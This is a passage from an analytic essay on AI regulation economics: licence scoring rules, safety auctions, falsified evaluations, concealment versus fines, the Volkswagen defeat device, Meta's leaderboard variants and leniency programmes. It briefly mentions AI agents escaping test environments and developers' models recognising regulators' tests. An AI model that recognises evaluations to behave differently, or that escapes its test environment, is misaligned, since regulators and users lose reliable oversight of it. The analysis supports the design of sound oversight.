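Convexity is necessary because a developer with two bad models can send each request to one of them at random. The expected value of any licence is then a weighted average of what the two models would earn separately, so if neither could earn more than *C*, the mixture can't either. Any menu that keeps out both bad models therefore also keeps out all their mixtures. Conversely, if *N* is closed and convex and *Q* lies outside it, some scoring rule gives *Q* a higher average score than any member of *N*. The regulator can rescale the scores so that the best non-compliant developer expects exactly *C* and the developer with *Q* expects more.

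A minimum average score meets the condition, because mixing two models with averages below the limit cannot produce an average above it. A checklist usually does not. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 85% of those about hacking:

| Model | Biology | Hacking | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 98% | No |
| B | 98% | 80% | No |
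| A or B at random, equally often | 89% | 89% | Yes |

The models that fail each requirement form a convex set, but a model is non-compliant if it fails either one, and the union of the two sets is not convex. A menu that tests one request and keeps out models A and B must also keep out their mixture. It would then keep out an honest developer whose single model refuses 89% of each kind of request, because that model's results have the same distribution as the mixture's.

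Singh and colleagues point out that a regulator can still keep out all non-compliant developers by regulating the convex hull, which is the set of non-compliant distributions and all their mixtures. This also keeps out compliant developers inside the hull. If half of the test requests are about biology and half about hacking, the hull contains every model whose two refusal rates average 92.5% or less. A model that refuses 92% of both would be kept out despite exceeding each requirement by seven percentage points, while a model that refuses every hacking request and 86% of the biology requests would be allowed in.

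They also suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average. But a regulator that required only an average above 85% would admit a model that refused every hacking request and only 71% of the biology requests, far short of the biology requirement.

### What a larger sample changes

The impossibility result is less restrictive when the licence depends on many test requests together. In the theorem, the evidence is a single draw from the developer's distribution, so mixing two models averages their payoffs. With many independent draws, a regulator can estimate the two refusal rates separately.

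Suppose it tests 1,000 requests of each kind and pays $250 million only if the model refuses at least 870 of each. A model that refuses 85% or less of either kind has at most about a 4% chance of passing, so its developer expects at most about $10 million and will not pay the $15 million fee. A model that refuses 89% of both passes about 96% of the time, so its developer expects about $240 million. The sorting is still imperfect, because a developer whose model refuses 86% of both would also stay out. A larger test could let that developer in.

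Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem of mixtures with three prohibited distributions over three possible results:

| Distribution | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| *P*₂ | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| *P*₃ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Equal mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A naive regulator compares the developer's results with each prohibited distribution but not with their mixtures. Suppose the three results occur equally often. The likelihood of three observations, one of each result, is (1/3)³ = 0.03704 under the mixture that gives each result probability 1/3, and 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.03675 under each prohibited distribution. The ratio is only 1.0078, but it compounds with every three observations. After 1,000 observations, the results are about 13 times as likely under the mixture as under any prohibited distribution.

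If the licence equals the fee multiplied by this ratio, a developer that paid $15 million would receive a licence of about $200 million. A regulator that also prohibits the mixtures would compare the results with the mixture itself. The ratio could never exceed 1, so the developer would have no reason to apply.

Singh and colleagues regard the naive regulator's decision as a failure, because the developer got a licence without improving any of its models. Whether it is a failure depends on the purpose of the requirement. If the regulator cares only about how often users get each result, the mixture may be acceptable, because its frequencies differ from those of the three prohibited distributions. If the prohibited frequencies are signs of a deeper fault, such as a model that relies on irrelevant information, mixing three faulty models hides the fault without removing it. A regulator should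 decide which of these applies before it extends the ban to every mixture.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Singh and colleagues tried the scheme on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well on that data by using the background instead of the bird.

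The experiment compared a non-compliant model, trained in the ordinary way, with a compliant model. Ordinary training often leads a model to rely on the background, and the compliant model was trained with a method that reduces this reliance. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250, which corresponds to an error rate of 6%. The regulator used the first 300 samples to find the prohibited distribution closest to the developer's results. After that, the value of the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the other licence was never worth enough to recover the fee. Most of the difference came from hard photographs, such as waterbirds on land.

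The experiment shows that the calculation can work on real image classifiers, but the regulator's task was unusually easy. The regulator defined the prohibited set as every mixture of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing, so it already had a good description of the models it was trying to exclude. A regulator of advanced AI would have to describe dangerous behaviour that it may never have seen.

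In a second, simulated experiment, the regulator had no such description. It allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between the rates at which a model gave two groups a favourable prediction, and estimated that gap with a simple statistic that tends to overstate it. This kept non-compliant developers out, but compliant ones took part only if their gap was about 0.45 or smaller.

Rare failures would be harder to test for than either of these. Suppose a model must fail catastrophically in fewer than one in 100,000 uses. To show this at an error rate of 6%, a developer would need about 281,000 tests without a failure. For some dangers, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment, it may be impossible to run that many realistic tests.

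### When expected money does not decide

The licence deters a non-compliant developer only if the developer cares about its average profit and the regulator knows how much passing is worth. Suppose the regulator believes the $250 million cap covers everything the developer can gain, but a licence would also let the developer raise $750 million from investors. If the test wrongly passes 6% of non-compliant developers, such a developer would pay a $15 million fee for an expected gain of $60 million. A limit on the price of the service would not prevent this.

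Risk aversion strengthens deterrence but also drives away some honest developers, because even a good product can fail the test. Bates and colleagues show that if non-compliant companies would stay out when they care only about average profit, they will also stay out when they dislike risk. A developer close to bankruptcy may instead gamble its last $15 million on a 6% chance of survival.

*C*/*R* is therefore the highest error rate that removes the profit from bluffing, and a regulator may want a much lower one. If a reckless developer applies anyway, a 6% error rate gives a dangerous model a 6% chance of approval. A lower error rate reduces that chance, but good models then fail more often unless the regulator runs more tests.

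Raising the fee would deter bluffing without making the test stricter, but small developers may be unable to pay it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme could raise the cost of entering the market and strengthen the largest companies. They also warn that a poorly chosen requirement could give weak standards false legitimacy, because the scheme would sort developers perfectly but by the wrong criterion.

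### Prizes for beating the threshold

Even a perfect licence scheme gives developers no reason to do more than comply. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) starts from this weakness. The paper assumes that a developer chooses how much to spend on making its model compliant, and that spending more always makes the model more compliant. The cost of reaching the legal threshold is *p*, and the value of being allowed to release the model is *d*.

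With only a threshold, a developer that spends *b* earns *d* − *b* if *b* is at least *p*, and −*b* otherwise. Every dollar beyond *p* reduces its profit, so developers spend exactly *p* if *d* is larger than *p*, and stay out if it isn't. A tax on realised harm would reward further safety work, but only if the regulator could measure the harm.

Bornstein and colleagues add a contest. The regulator rejects every model below the threshold, pairs the rest at random and gives the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The losing model can still go on sale. The contest is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Here the bid is the money a developer spends on safety, which it cannot recover.

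Let *v* be the value of the premium to a developer. It knows its own *v* but only the distribution of its rivals' values. In equilibrium it spends

*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀*ᵛ* *F*(*x*) d*x*,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a rival values the premium at *x* or less. Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, in units of $100 million. Then *F*(*x*) = 2*x*, and the extra spending is 2*v*² − *v*² = *v*².

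To check this, suppose all the rivals spend the square of their value beyond the threshold. A developer that spends *w*² extra beats any rival whose value is below *w*, so it wins with probability 2*w*. Its expected gain is 2*wv* − *w*², which is largest when *w* = *v*. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Value of the premium | Extra spending | Chance of winning | Expected gain after extra spending |
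|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 50% | 6.25 |
| 40 | 16 | 80% | 16 |

The contest can also attract developers that would otherwise stay out. If compliance costs $50 million and release is worth $45 million, a developer loses $5 million under a bare threshold. If it values the premium at $40 million, the contest adds an expected $16 million, so it joins and expects to make $11 million.

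On average in this example, developers each spend an extra $8.3 million and expect to win premiums they value at $16.7 million. Each extra dollar spent on safety therefore requires about two dollars of premium. That may be worthwhile if the premium is faster review, which could cost the public little, but less so if it is cash.

The contest may also leave the least safe model on the market no safer than before, because a developer that places little value on the premium spends hardly anything beyond *p*. If one bad model could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would do better to raise the threshold, even though some developers would leave.

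### What the auction simulations measured

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises participation by up to 15% and compliance by up to 20% compared with a bare threshold. Both figures come from calculations with imaginary developers. The researchers drew each developer's total value either evenly between 0 and 1 or from a bell-shaped distribution over the same range. A random share of this value, up to half, came from the premium, and the rest from release. They then applied their formulas at different threshold costs. The participation gain nearly disappeared when compliance was very cheap, because almost everyone took part under either rule, and when it was very expensive, because almost no one did.

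The 20% figure is the increase in average spending on compliance, not in the number of models that complied or in their safety. In a separate simulation of 100,000 contests, a developer whose rival followed the formula did worse if it spent more or less than the amount given by the formula. This supports the mathematics, but the researchers programmed the simulated rivals to follow the theory.

The experiments with real AI models tested only whether compliance costs more. As the minority group's share of a set of face photographs rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfair errors in classifying gender fell from 22.55 to 9.38. The additional data counted as the cost but was not priced. The result makes it plausible that fairness requires spending in this case, but it doesn't show that the most expensive safety programme produces the safest advanced model.

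The auction depends on that link between spending and safety, which is the same for every developer in the model. If one company had a much cheaper safety technique, it could win without much effort, and its rivals might stop trying. The few companies that build the most advanced models might also know one another's plans well enough to take turns winning. The contest would be more likely to work as the formula predicts in a market with many similar developers.

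### Whether the tests measure the model in use

The licence and the auction both assume that the regulator tests the same model the public will use. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of honest evaluation to future work. They suggest that developers could give the regulator the model's weights or online access to it, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter cheating.

A model can change after its test even if the developer isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the contracts and documentation of six AI providers. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. Four providers used general model names that they redirect to newer models. Four also offered names for fixed versions, but according to OpenAI's documentation, changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the output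 of the same model.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies providers that save money by silently sending some requests to cheaper, worse models. It proposes tying the provider's pay to a running test of quality, which uses the same kind of score as the gradual licence. The payment rule remains valid even though customers may leave at any time.

A regulator could adapt this by testing the released model throughout the year and holding back part of the licence's value until the results are in. It could also require a new test whenever the developer changed the model, although frequent changes would make this expensive. The regulator would have to run the continuing tests through ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise the developer could serve the approved model to the regulator and a cheaper one to everyone else.

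## Spending on the appearance of compliance

A developer that serves one model to the regulator and a cheaper one to the public is falsifying its evidence, and spending money on that instead of on its product. A payment that rises with a test score also rewards developers for inflating the score, and a larger fine makes it worth spending more to avoid detection.

### What a reward per point buys

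Suppose a regulator pays a developer *b* for each point of a safety score. The score is *e* + *a*, where *e* is real safety effort and *a* is falsification, such as training the model on leaked test questions. Real effort costs the developer *e*²/2 and falsification costs it *a*²/(2*m*), so a larger *m* means that falsification is easier. The developer chooses *e* and *a* to maximise

*b*(*e* + *a*) − *e*²/2 − *a*²/(2*m*).

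The next unit of real effort costs *e*, and the next unit of falsification costs *a*/*m*. The developer adds each until its cost reaches the reward, so it chooses *e* = *b* and *a* = *mb*. A larger reward therefore raises both in the same proportion. If *m* is 1, half of the score is false whatever the reward.

This limits how much the regulator should pay. Suppose each unit of real effort is worth $10 million to the public and falsification is worth nothing. The reward only moves money from the regulator to the developer, so the net benefit is the value of the real effort minus the cost of both activities, or 10*b* − (1 + *m*)*b*²/2. It is largest when *b* = 10/(1 + *m*). In millions of dollars:

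| Ease of falsification, *m* | Best reward per point | Real effort | Falsification | Net benefit | Net benefit at a reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −150 |

When *m* is 1, raising the reward from 5 to 10 doubles the real effort. But the effort and the falsification together then cost 100, which offsets the public's entire gain.

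The best reward produces a score of 10 in every row, so a regulator that sees only the score cannot tell whether it reflects ten units of effort or two. The score can also mislead a regulator that compares developers. At a reward of 5, a developer with an *m* of 0.25 scores 6.25 and one with an *m* of 1 scores 10, although both have done the same safety work. In a contest like the one Bornstein and colleagues propose, the developer that is better at falsifying would win the premium.

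The constant proportion assumes that both costs start at zero and rise in the same way. Suppose instead that a developer with an *m* of 1 must spend 8 before it can falsify at all. Falsification earns it *b*²/2 before that expense, so it has no reason to start unless the reward exceeds 4. A reward of 4 then produces four units of real effort and no falsification. The net benefit is 32, compared with 25 when there is no initial expense. Keeping the test questions secret might create such an expense.

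### Work that the score leaves out

Rewards can also draw honest effort away from work that isn't measured, and can lead people to falsify the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper also cites a 1989 news report about a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to her students to improve her own rating.

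They show that the best contract sometimes contains no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and attentive to detail. The job is worthless without these qualities. The builder cares only about total working time and will work some hours for a fixed sum. Any bonus for speed would draw all of the builder's time away from the unmeasured work, so the homeowner should pay a fixed sum even if the builder does not mind risk.

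An AI developer might have ten safety researchers, who can either improve the model's results on a published test or look for dangers that nobody has thought of. In this example, the value of their work is the number of people on one task multiplied by the number on the other. With a flat payment, the developer is willing to split them evenly, for a value of 25. If the regulator adds even a small bonus for test results, the developer moves all ten to the test and the value falls to zero, where it would stay even if the developer hired ten more people to work on the test.

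The result is this extreme because each person assigned to one task is taken from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger reward for the measured task makes sense if work on that task makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, software that records a model's behaviour during a test might also help researchers find unexpected dangers. The argument for a flat payment also assumes that developers will do some safety work without a bonus, and lawsuits and customers give them some reason to.

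Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. A regulator could reward developers for their test results and pay an outside team a flat fee to search for unknown dangers, although that team might have its own reasons to slant its findings.

### When a larger fine encourages concealment

In the earlier audit example, a developer gained 60 by misreporting, the detection rate was 30%, and the false-positive rate was 5%. A fine of 240 was just enough to make honesty as good as misreporting. Both choices yield −12, excluding the 80 that the developer earned from the market either way.

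Now suppose the developer can spend 20 on concealment, perhaps by running unfavourable tests on machines that keep no logs, and that this cuts the detection rate to 10%. Misreporting then yields 60 − 20 − 24 = 16, against −12 for honesty. To make honesty as good as misreporting again, the fine *F* must satisfy (0.10 − 0.05)*F* ≥ 60 − 20, so it must be at least 800. The table shows the results for different fines, in millions of dollars.

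| Fine | Honesty | Misreporting openly | Misreporting with concealment | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.5 | 45 | 35 | Misreport openly |
| 240 | −12 | −12 | 16 | Misreport and conceal |
| 600 | −30 | −120 | −20 | Misreport and conceal |
| 850 | −42.5 | −195 | −45 | Report honestly |

Concealment lowers the expected fine by 20% of *F*, so a misreporting developer will pay 20 for it once the fine exceeds 100. Between 100 and 800, raising the fine prevents no misreports. The regulator catches only 10% of misreports instead of 30%, and the developer wastes 20 on hiding them. The European maximum of $600 million in the earlier example falls within this range, while the American maximums are too small to make this concealment worthwhile.

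With a fine of 800, an honest developer also expects to pay 40 in mistaken fines, up from 12. If concealment cut the detection rate to 7%, the fine would have to be 2,000, which is above the 1,600 at which honest developers leave the market. If it cut the rate to 5%, the same as the false-positive rate, no fine would deter misreporting unless the concealment cost at least as much as the developer gained by misreporting.

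*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) shows that the highest possible fine is not always best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. This weakens Becker's case for rare audits and very large fines, but does not always overturn it. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) shows that the maximum fine is always efficient if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. This result covers cases in which hiding and enforcement spending reinforce each other. Langlais also finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests, much as the higher fines in the table led to fewer detections.

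A regulator can punish concealment separately instead of raising the fine for everyone. Stanley (1995) argued that if the authorities can cheaply establish how much an offender concealed, the penalty should depend partly on that. In the example, the regulator could keep the ordinary fine at 240 and charge 520 for a concealed misreport. Concealment would then yield 40 − 52 = −12, the same as honesty. Honest developers would still expect to pay only 12, as long as auditors never mistook poor record-keeping for concealment. But a developer that concealed a misreport anyway would have more reason to hide the concealment.

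### Contracts that discourage falsification

A payment that jumps at a pass mark creates a strong reason to falsify results. Suppose a licence is worth $250 million at a score of 90 and nothing at 89. A developer that scores 89 could spend almost $250 million to fake one point and still profit. If the payment instead rose by $5 million per point and each faked point cost $6 million, the developer would lose $1 million on every point it faked and would have no financial reason to fake any.

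Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied this problem for two people who share a risk. One dislikes risk and has uncertain wealth, which they can misstate at a cost. The other does not mind risk. Among the contracts that give no reason to falsify, the best one typically sets a fixed payment when wealth is low, and a payment that rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of wealth when wealth is high. The person who dislikes risk must still bear some of it for the records to be honest.

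Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest levels of wealth. A regulator might similarly accept small exaggerations if stopping them would remove most of developers' incentive to improve.

### Approval tests that allow for falsification

In *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), a regulator must approve or reject products whose makers can falsify the inputs to a test. The makers always want approval, and larger falsifications cost more. The regulator announces in advance how likely it is to approve a product with each test result. The best such test sets the pass mark above the legal standard and relies on compliant makers to falsify inputs to reach it.

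One of Perez-Richet and Skreta's illustrations is easy to adapt to AI models. Let safety levels be spread evenly from −3 to 2, with 0 as the legal minimum, and let approval be worth $100 million to a developer. The cost of faking *d* points is proportional to *d*/(1 + *d*), so each further point costs less than the one before. The best test depends on how expensive falsification is:

| Cost of faking one point ($ million) | Pass mark | Compliant models approved | Non-compliant models approved, on average |
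|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 65 | 2 | 100% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% |
| 0 | No test works | 0% | 0% |

When faking one point costs $100 million, a non-compliant developer would have to fake more than a point to reach the pass mark of 1, which would cost more than approval is worth. The developer of a compliant model with a safety level of 0.5 can reach the mark for about $67 million, so it fakes the difference and passes. The regulator therefore approves exactly the models it wants to. If the pass mark were 0, a developer just below the minimum could cheaply fake the small difference.

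When faking a point costs $65 million, even the highest possible pass mark is too low to deter every non-compliant developer. Faking two points costs about $87 million, so a developer just below the minimum could gain $13 million by faking them. The regulator removes this incentive by giving that developer a 13% chance of approval without faking any points. Models further below the minimum get a smaller chance or none. The regulator gives up some accuracy by approving a few non-compliant models, mainly those close to the standard.

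Cheaper falsification makes the regulator reject good models as well. If falsification costs $50 million a point and top results guarantee approval, developers gain by disguising very unsafe models, so the regulator approves top results only 80% of the time. If falsification is free, the results contain no information, and the regulator in this example rejects every model because the average model is unsafe.

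Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best result requires compliant companies to falsify. The reason is similar to that in the earlier example, where predictable exaggeration set the medium-risk developer apart from the high-risk one. But in the paper's illustration, falsification may cost a compliant company more than half of what it would have earned if the regulator could see the truth, even when the regulator makes no mistakes.

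The scheme also gives a compliant developer that refuses to exaggerate a lower chance of approval than one that exaggerates, and a law that depends on exaggeration may encourage it elsewhere. Approving unsafe models by lottery would be hard to defend after one of them had hurt someone. The regulator also needs to know what falsification costs, because a pass mark that is right when it costs $100 million a point lets unsafe models through when it costs $50 million. The idea that transfers most easily to AI is to set the pass mark above the level of safety the regulator needs.

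Regulators do much better when they can detect falsification. In the model, a regulator that can detect it and commit to rejecting any developer that falsifies gets a perfect result. Without that commitment, the regulator may be tempted to approve an AI model that still looks good enough. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, in a simpler version with only safe and unsafe products, such a regulator can still get at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, even if falsification costs nothing. It does this by issuing several grades, including middling ones that are only just good enough for approval. When it detects falsification, it stops trusting those grades, so the developer loses approvals it would otherwise have received.

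Longer testing doesn't remove the problem. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an employer keeps a worker of unknown quality on probation, and a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. The employer cannot commit to its future decisions, and the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively it can test. A regulator that kept an AI model on probation might likewise have to learn about the model more slowly than its budget allows.

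### Audits of evidence that is easy to fake

Audits can make falsification more expensive, which has the same effect as lowering *m* in the model of rewards. In that example, lowering *m* from 1 to 0.25 raised the best net benefit from 25 to 40, so the regulator could spend up to 15 on audits that achieved this reduction without ending up worse off.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) analyse audits of this kind for lenders and other organisations that score applicants. Researchers using earlier models usually advised such organisations to give less weight to information that is easy to fake, or to ignore it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the organisation choose how often to audit each kind of information and how severely to punish a fake.

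In the main example, an applicant gains 1 if accepted and loses 1 if caught, a difference of 2. The applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or can overstate income for 0.3 or assets for 0.2. A 5% detection rate adds an expected loss of 0.1 to each fake, so the applicant overstates assets at a total cost of 0.3. A 40% detection rate raises the total cost of overstating income to 1.1 and assets to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

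A detection rate of 20% for assets and 15% for income would have been enough. But auditing assets alone would fail, because if the detection rate for income stayed at 5%, the applicant would overstate income for a total cost of 0.4. Similarly, an AI regulator that audited test scores but not incident records might shift falsification from the scores to the records. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that deciding which kinds of evidence to audit is NP-hard when people have several overlapping ways to cheat and inspections are limited.

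Once audits are frequent enough to stop falsification, further audits only produce more false accusations. In the paper's model, a private firm that does not bear the harm of these accusations prefers the maximum penalty and few audits, while a planner who counts the harm prefers milder penalties and more audits. In the paper's example, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much people gain by faking, so the planner should increase detection when faking is more rewarding. Concealment, which the model leaves out, strengthens the case for more detection.

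These results come from proofs and simulations with invented populations. They show how audits could change behaviour but do not measure how applicants or AI companies have responded to real audits.

### Gaming repeated audits

Companies that falsify reports can also exploit the timing of audits and the amount of evidence in each report. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to an auditor every six months for twelve rounds. The auditor flags a report if its figure differs from the true one by more than a statistical margin of error, which is wider when the report covers fewer cases. They ran five reporting strategies against five audit policies and repeated the simulation 30 times. The table gives the average number of rounds before detection for three of the strategies.

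| Audit policy | Always overstates by 5 points | Overstates only when no audit is due | Overstates by 5 points and reports on fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum number of cases | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Regular audits, then constant audits after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

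The middle strategy succeeded because the company knew when the regular audits would happen. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random audit dates secret. The auditor caught a company that always overstated its figure after an average of 1.3 rounds, and a company that guessed the dates and reported honestly on them after an average of 2.1 rounds. It caught both in all 30 runs.

Secrecy does not solve the problem in the last column. The company cut the number of cases from 1,000 to 100. This widened the margin of error from about 3 points to about 10, so a false increase of 5 points looked like chance. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the trick at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company with few users.

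In a subtler strategy, the company drew five estimates of the same figure and reported the highest. Its reports were 4.5 points too high on average. An auditor who checked every third round caught the company after 2.7 rounds. With a wider margin, meant to prevent false alarms across repeated audits, detection took 4.2 rounds.

The researchers wrote the strategies themselves and gave the simulated company no profits or fines, so the study cannot show which strategy a real company would choose. It does identify loopholes that larger fines would leave open.

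### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and made the pollution controls work properly during it, but less effectively on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and reported it in 2014. Regulators investigated, and the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

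This was very close to a false regulatory report, because Volkswagen gave regulators evidence about a legal limit and had designed the software to make that evidence misleading. Its regulators also depended on manufacturers much as AI regulators depend on developers. Perez-Richet and Skreta quote the US Environmental Protection Agency as explaining that carmakers perform most emissions tests at their own facilities, while the agency audits the data and runs some tests itself.

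Repeating the official test would have produced the same misleading result. The researchers found the problem because they measured the cars in ordinary use, which anyone with a car and the right equipment could do. Outsiders could test a publicly available AI model in a similar way, but not one that its developer used only internally.

The Volkswagen case also shows that falsification can become cheap after the initial expense. Once the company had written the software, installing it in another car cost almost nothing. A developer that found a way to recognise a regulator's tests could likewise reuse that method for every later model.

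### Meta's 27 test variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in a single month before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. An unstated policy let a few companies test many variants and publish only the scores they liked.

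Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even if each score is accurate on average. If the 27 variants had been equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the highest score's advantage is real, but a reader who sees only that score cannot tell how much.

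Competitors brought the practice to light. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. In 2024 they noticed that users were seeing one of these models less often than its commercial rivals. They contacted the organisers and learned that some companies were testing variants privately. They then collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site, along with the anonymous models' answers about their identity. The researchers disclosed their stake in the leaderboard and submitted private variants of their own to measure the advantage of private testing.

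The Llama 4 version that ranked second on the leaderboard gave expressive answers full of emojis, but the public version did not, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users had already noticed this difference. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

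This resembles a false regulatory report much less than Volkswagen's software does. Meta owed the leaderboard no legal duty, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The score was real, but it belonged to a model that the public could not download, and readers did not know about the other variants.

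If a developer selected its safety results in the same way, every number it reported to a regulator could be true. The Californian and European rules against misleading information might still apply, but only if the regulator knew about the other tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit private testing, perhaps to three variants at a time. Requiring developers to register each safety test in advance would serve a similar purpose, if the rule covered versions they never released.

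The leaderboard also gave companies a reason to train for the test. In one experiment, Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A complete list of scores would not have revealed this training, because the model really did improve on that test. An evaluator would have needed questions of a different kind to find out whether the model had improved more generally.

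## Paying for disclosure by developers, employees and rivals

Volkswagen knew about its emissions software, and Meta knew about its 27 test variants, before any outsider did. A regulator can try to get this kind of information by reducing penalties for developers that confess, by paying employees who come forward, or by paying each developer according to how its report compares with a rival's.

### A smaller fine for confessing

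If a developer pays the full fine whether it confesses or an auditor catches it, it will keep quiet and hope to escape. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out that a violator who confesses should pay a lower fine, equal to what it would pay on average if it stayed silent.

In the earlier audit example, the regulator audits half of all developers, the detection rate is 30%, the false-positive rate is 5% and the fine is $240 million. A developer that breaks a rule and stays silent expects to pay $72 million. Suppose the regulator charges $72 million for a confession and does not audit developers that confess. Breaking the rule still costs $72 million on average, and an honest developer still expects to pay $12 million in mistaken fines. A violation therefore pays only if it brings in more than $60 million, as before.

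The regulator saves money because it has fewer developers to audit. If 20 out of 100 developers gain enough to break the rule and then confess, the regulator audits half of the other 80, which takes 40 audits instead of the 50 it would need without confessions. In practice it would set the charge slightly below $72 million, so that confessing is strictly better for a developer than staying silent.

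Confessions have other advantages. A developer that dislikes risk would rather pay $72 million for certain than face a 30% chance of paying $240 million. Kaplow and Shavell also note that learning of a toxic spill early can make the damage easier to limit, and the same is true of an AI agent that has escaped its test environment.

The discount should shrink as the regulator learns more. If a journalist has already obtained the developer's logs and the chance of detection has risen to 90%, the charge should be $216 million. A regulator that still accepted $72 million would encourage developers to wait until they were about to be caught.

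Kaplow and Shavell point out that once the guilty developers have confessed, every developer the regulator condemns after an audit is innocent. In the example, the regulator wrongly condemns four of the 80 honest developers on average (5%) and catches nobody else. This makes the commitment problem worse, because the regulator must keep auditing or nobody would confess.

Some developers will stay silent even when the charge for confessing is right on average. Some may underestimate the chance of detection or not realise that they have broken a rule, and others know that an auditor is unlikely to catch them. In the earlier example, concealment cost $20 million and left an expected fine of $24 million, so a developer with that option would pay at most $44 million to confess. The regulator could lower the charge to $44 million, and developers would then stop wasting money on concealment. But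 the lower charge would also tempt developers that could not hide a violation and would otherwise have obeyed the rule.

The saving from self-reporting also depends on how the regulator enforces its rules. Kaplow and Shavell observe that if drivers reported their own speeding, the police would still need about as many officers to catch those who didn't. A regulator that kept permanent staff inside every AI company would also save little if companies reported their own violations.

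### Antitrust leniency and the missing accomplice

The best evidence on rewarding confessions comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or otherwise avoid competing. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess usually escapes the fine. The OECD's database covers 66 jurisdictions, of which 61 have such a programme. In 2025, one maker of car starter batteries avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion this way, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

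*The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) cites a 2017 survey in which leniency accounted for about half of detected cartels in Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand, and for 80% in the European Union. These shares may include an unknown number of cartels that the authorities would have found anyway. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested a model of cartel behaviour on 20 years of American cases. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence, though nobody can count undetected cartels.

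Leniency can also weaken over time. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta suggests several possible causes, including that cartels' victims filed lawsuits and that authorities relied on confessions and neglected their own investigations. According to the OECD (2025), applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, then fell by 20% in 2024.

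A regulator can forgive its own fine, but an AI developer that confesses may give victims the evidence they need to claim damages. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so forgiving them would be little compensation for a developer that might lose hundreds of millions in court.

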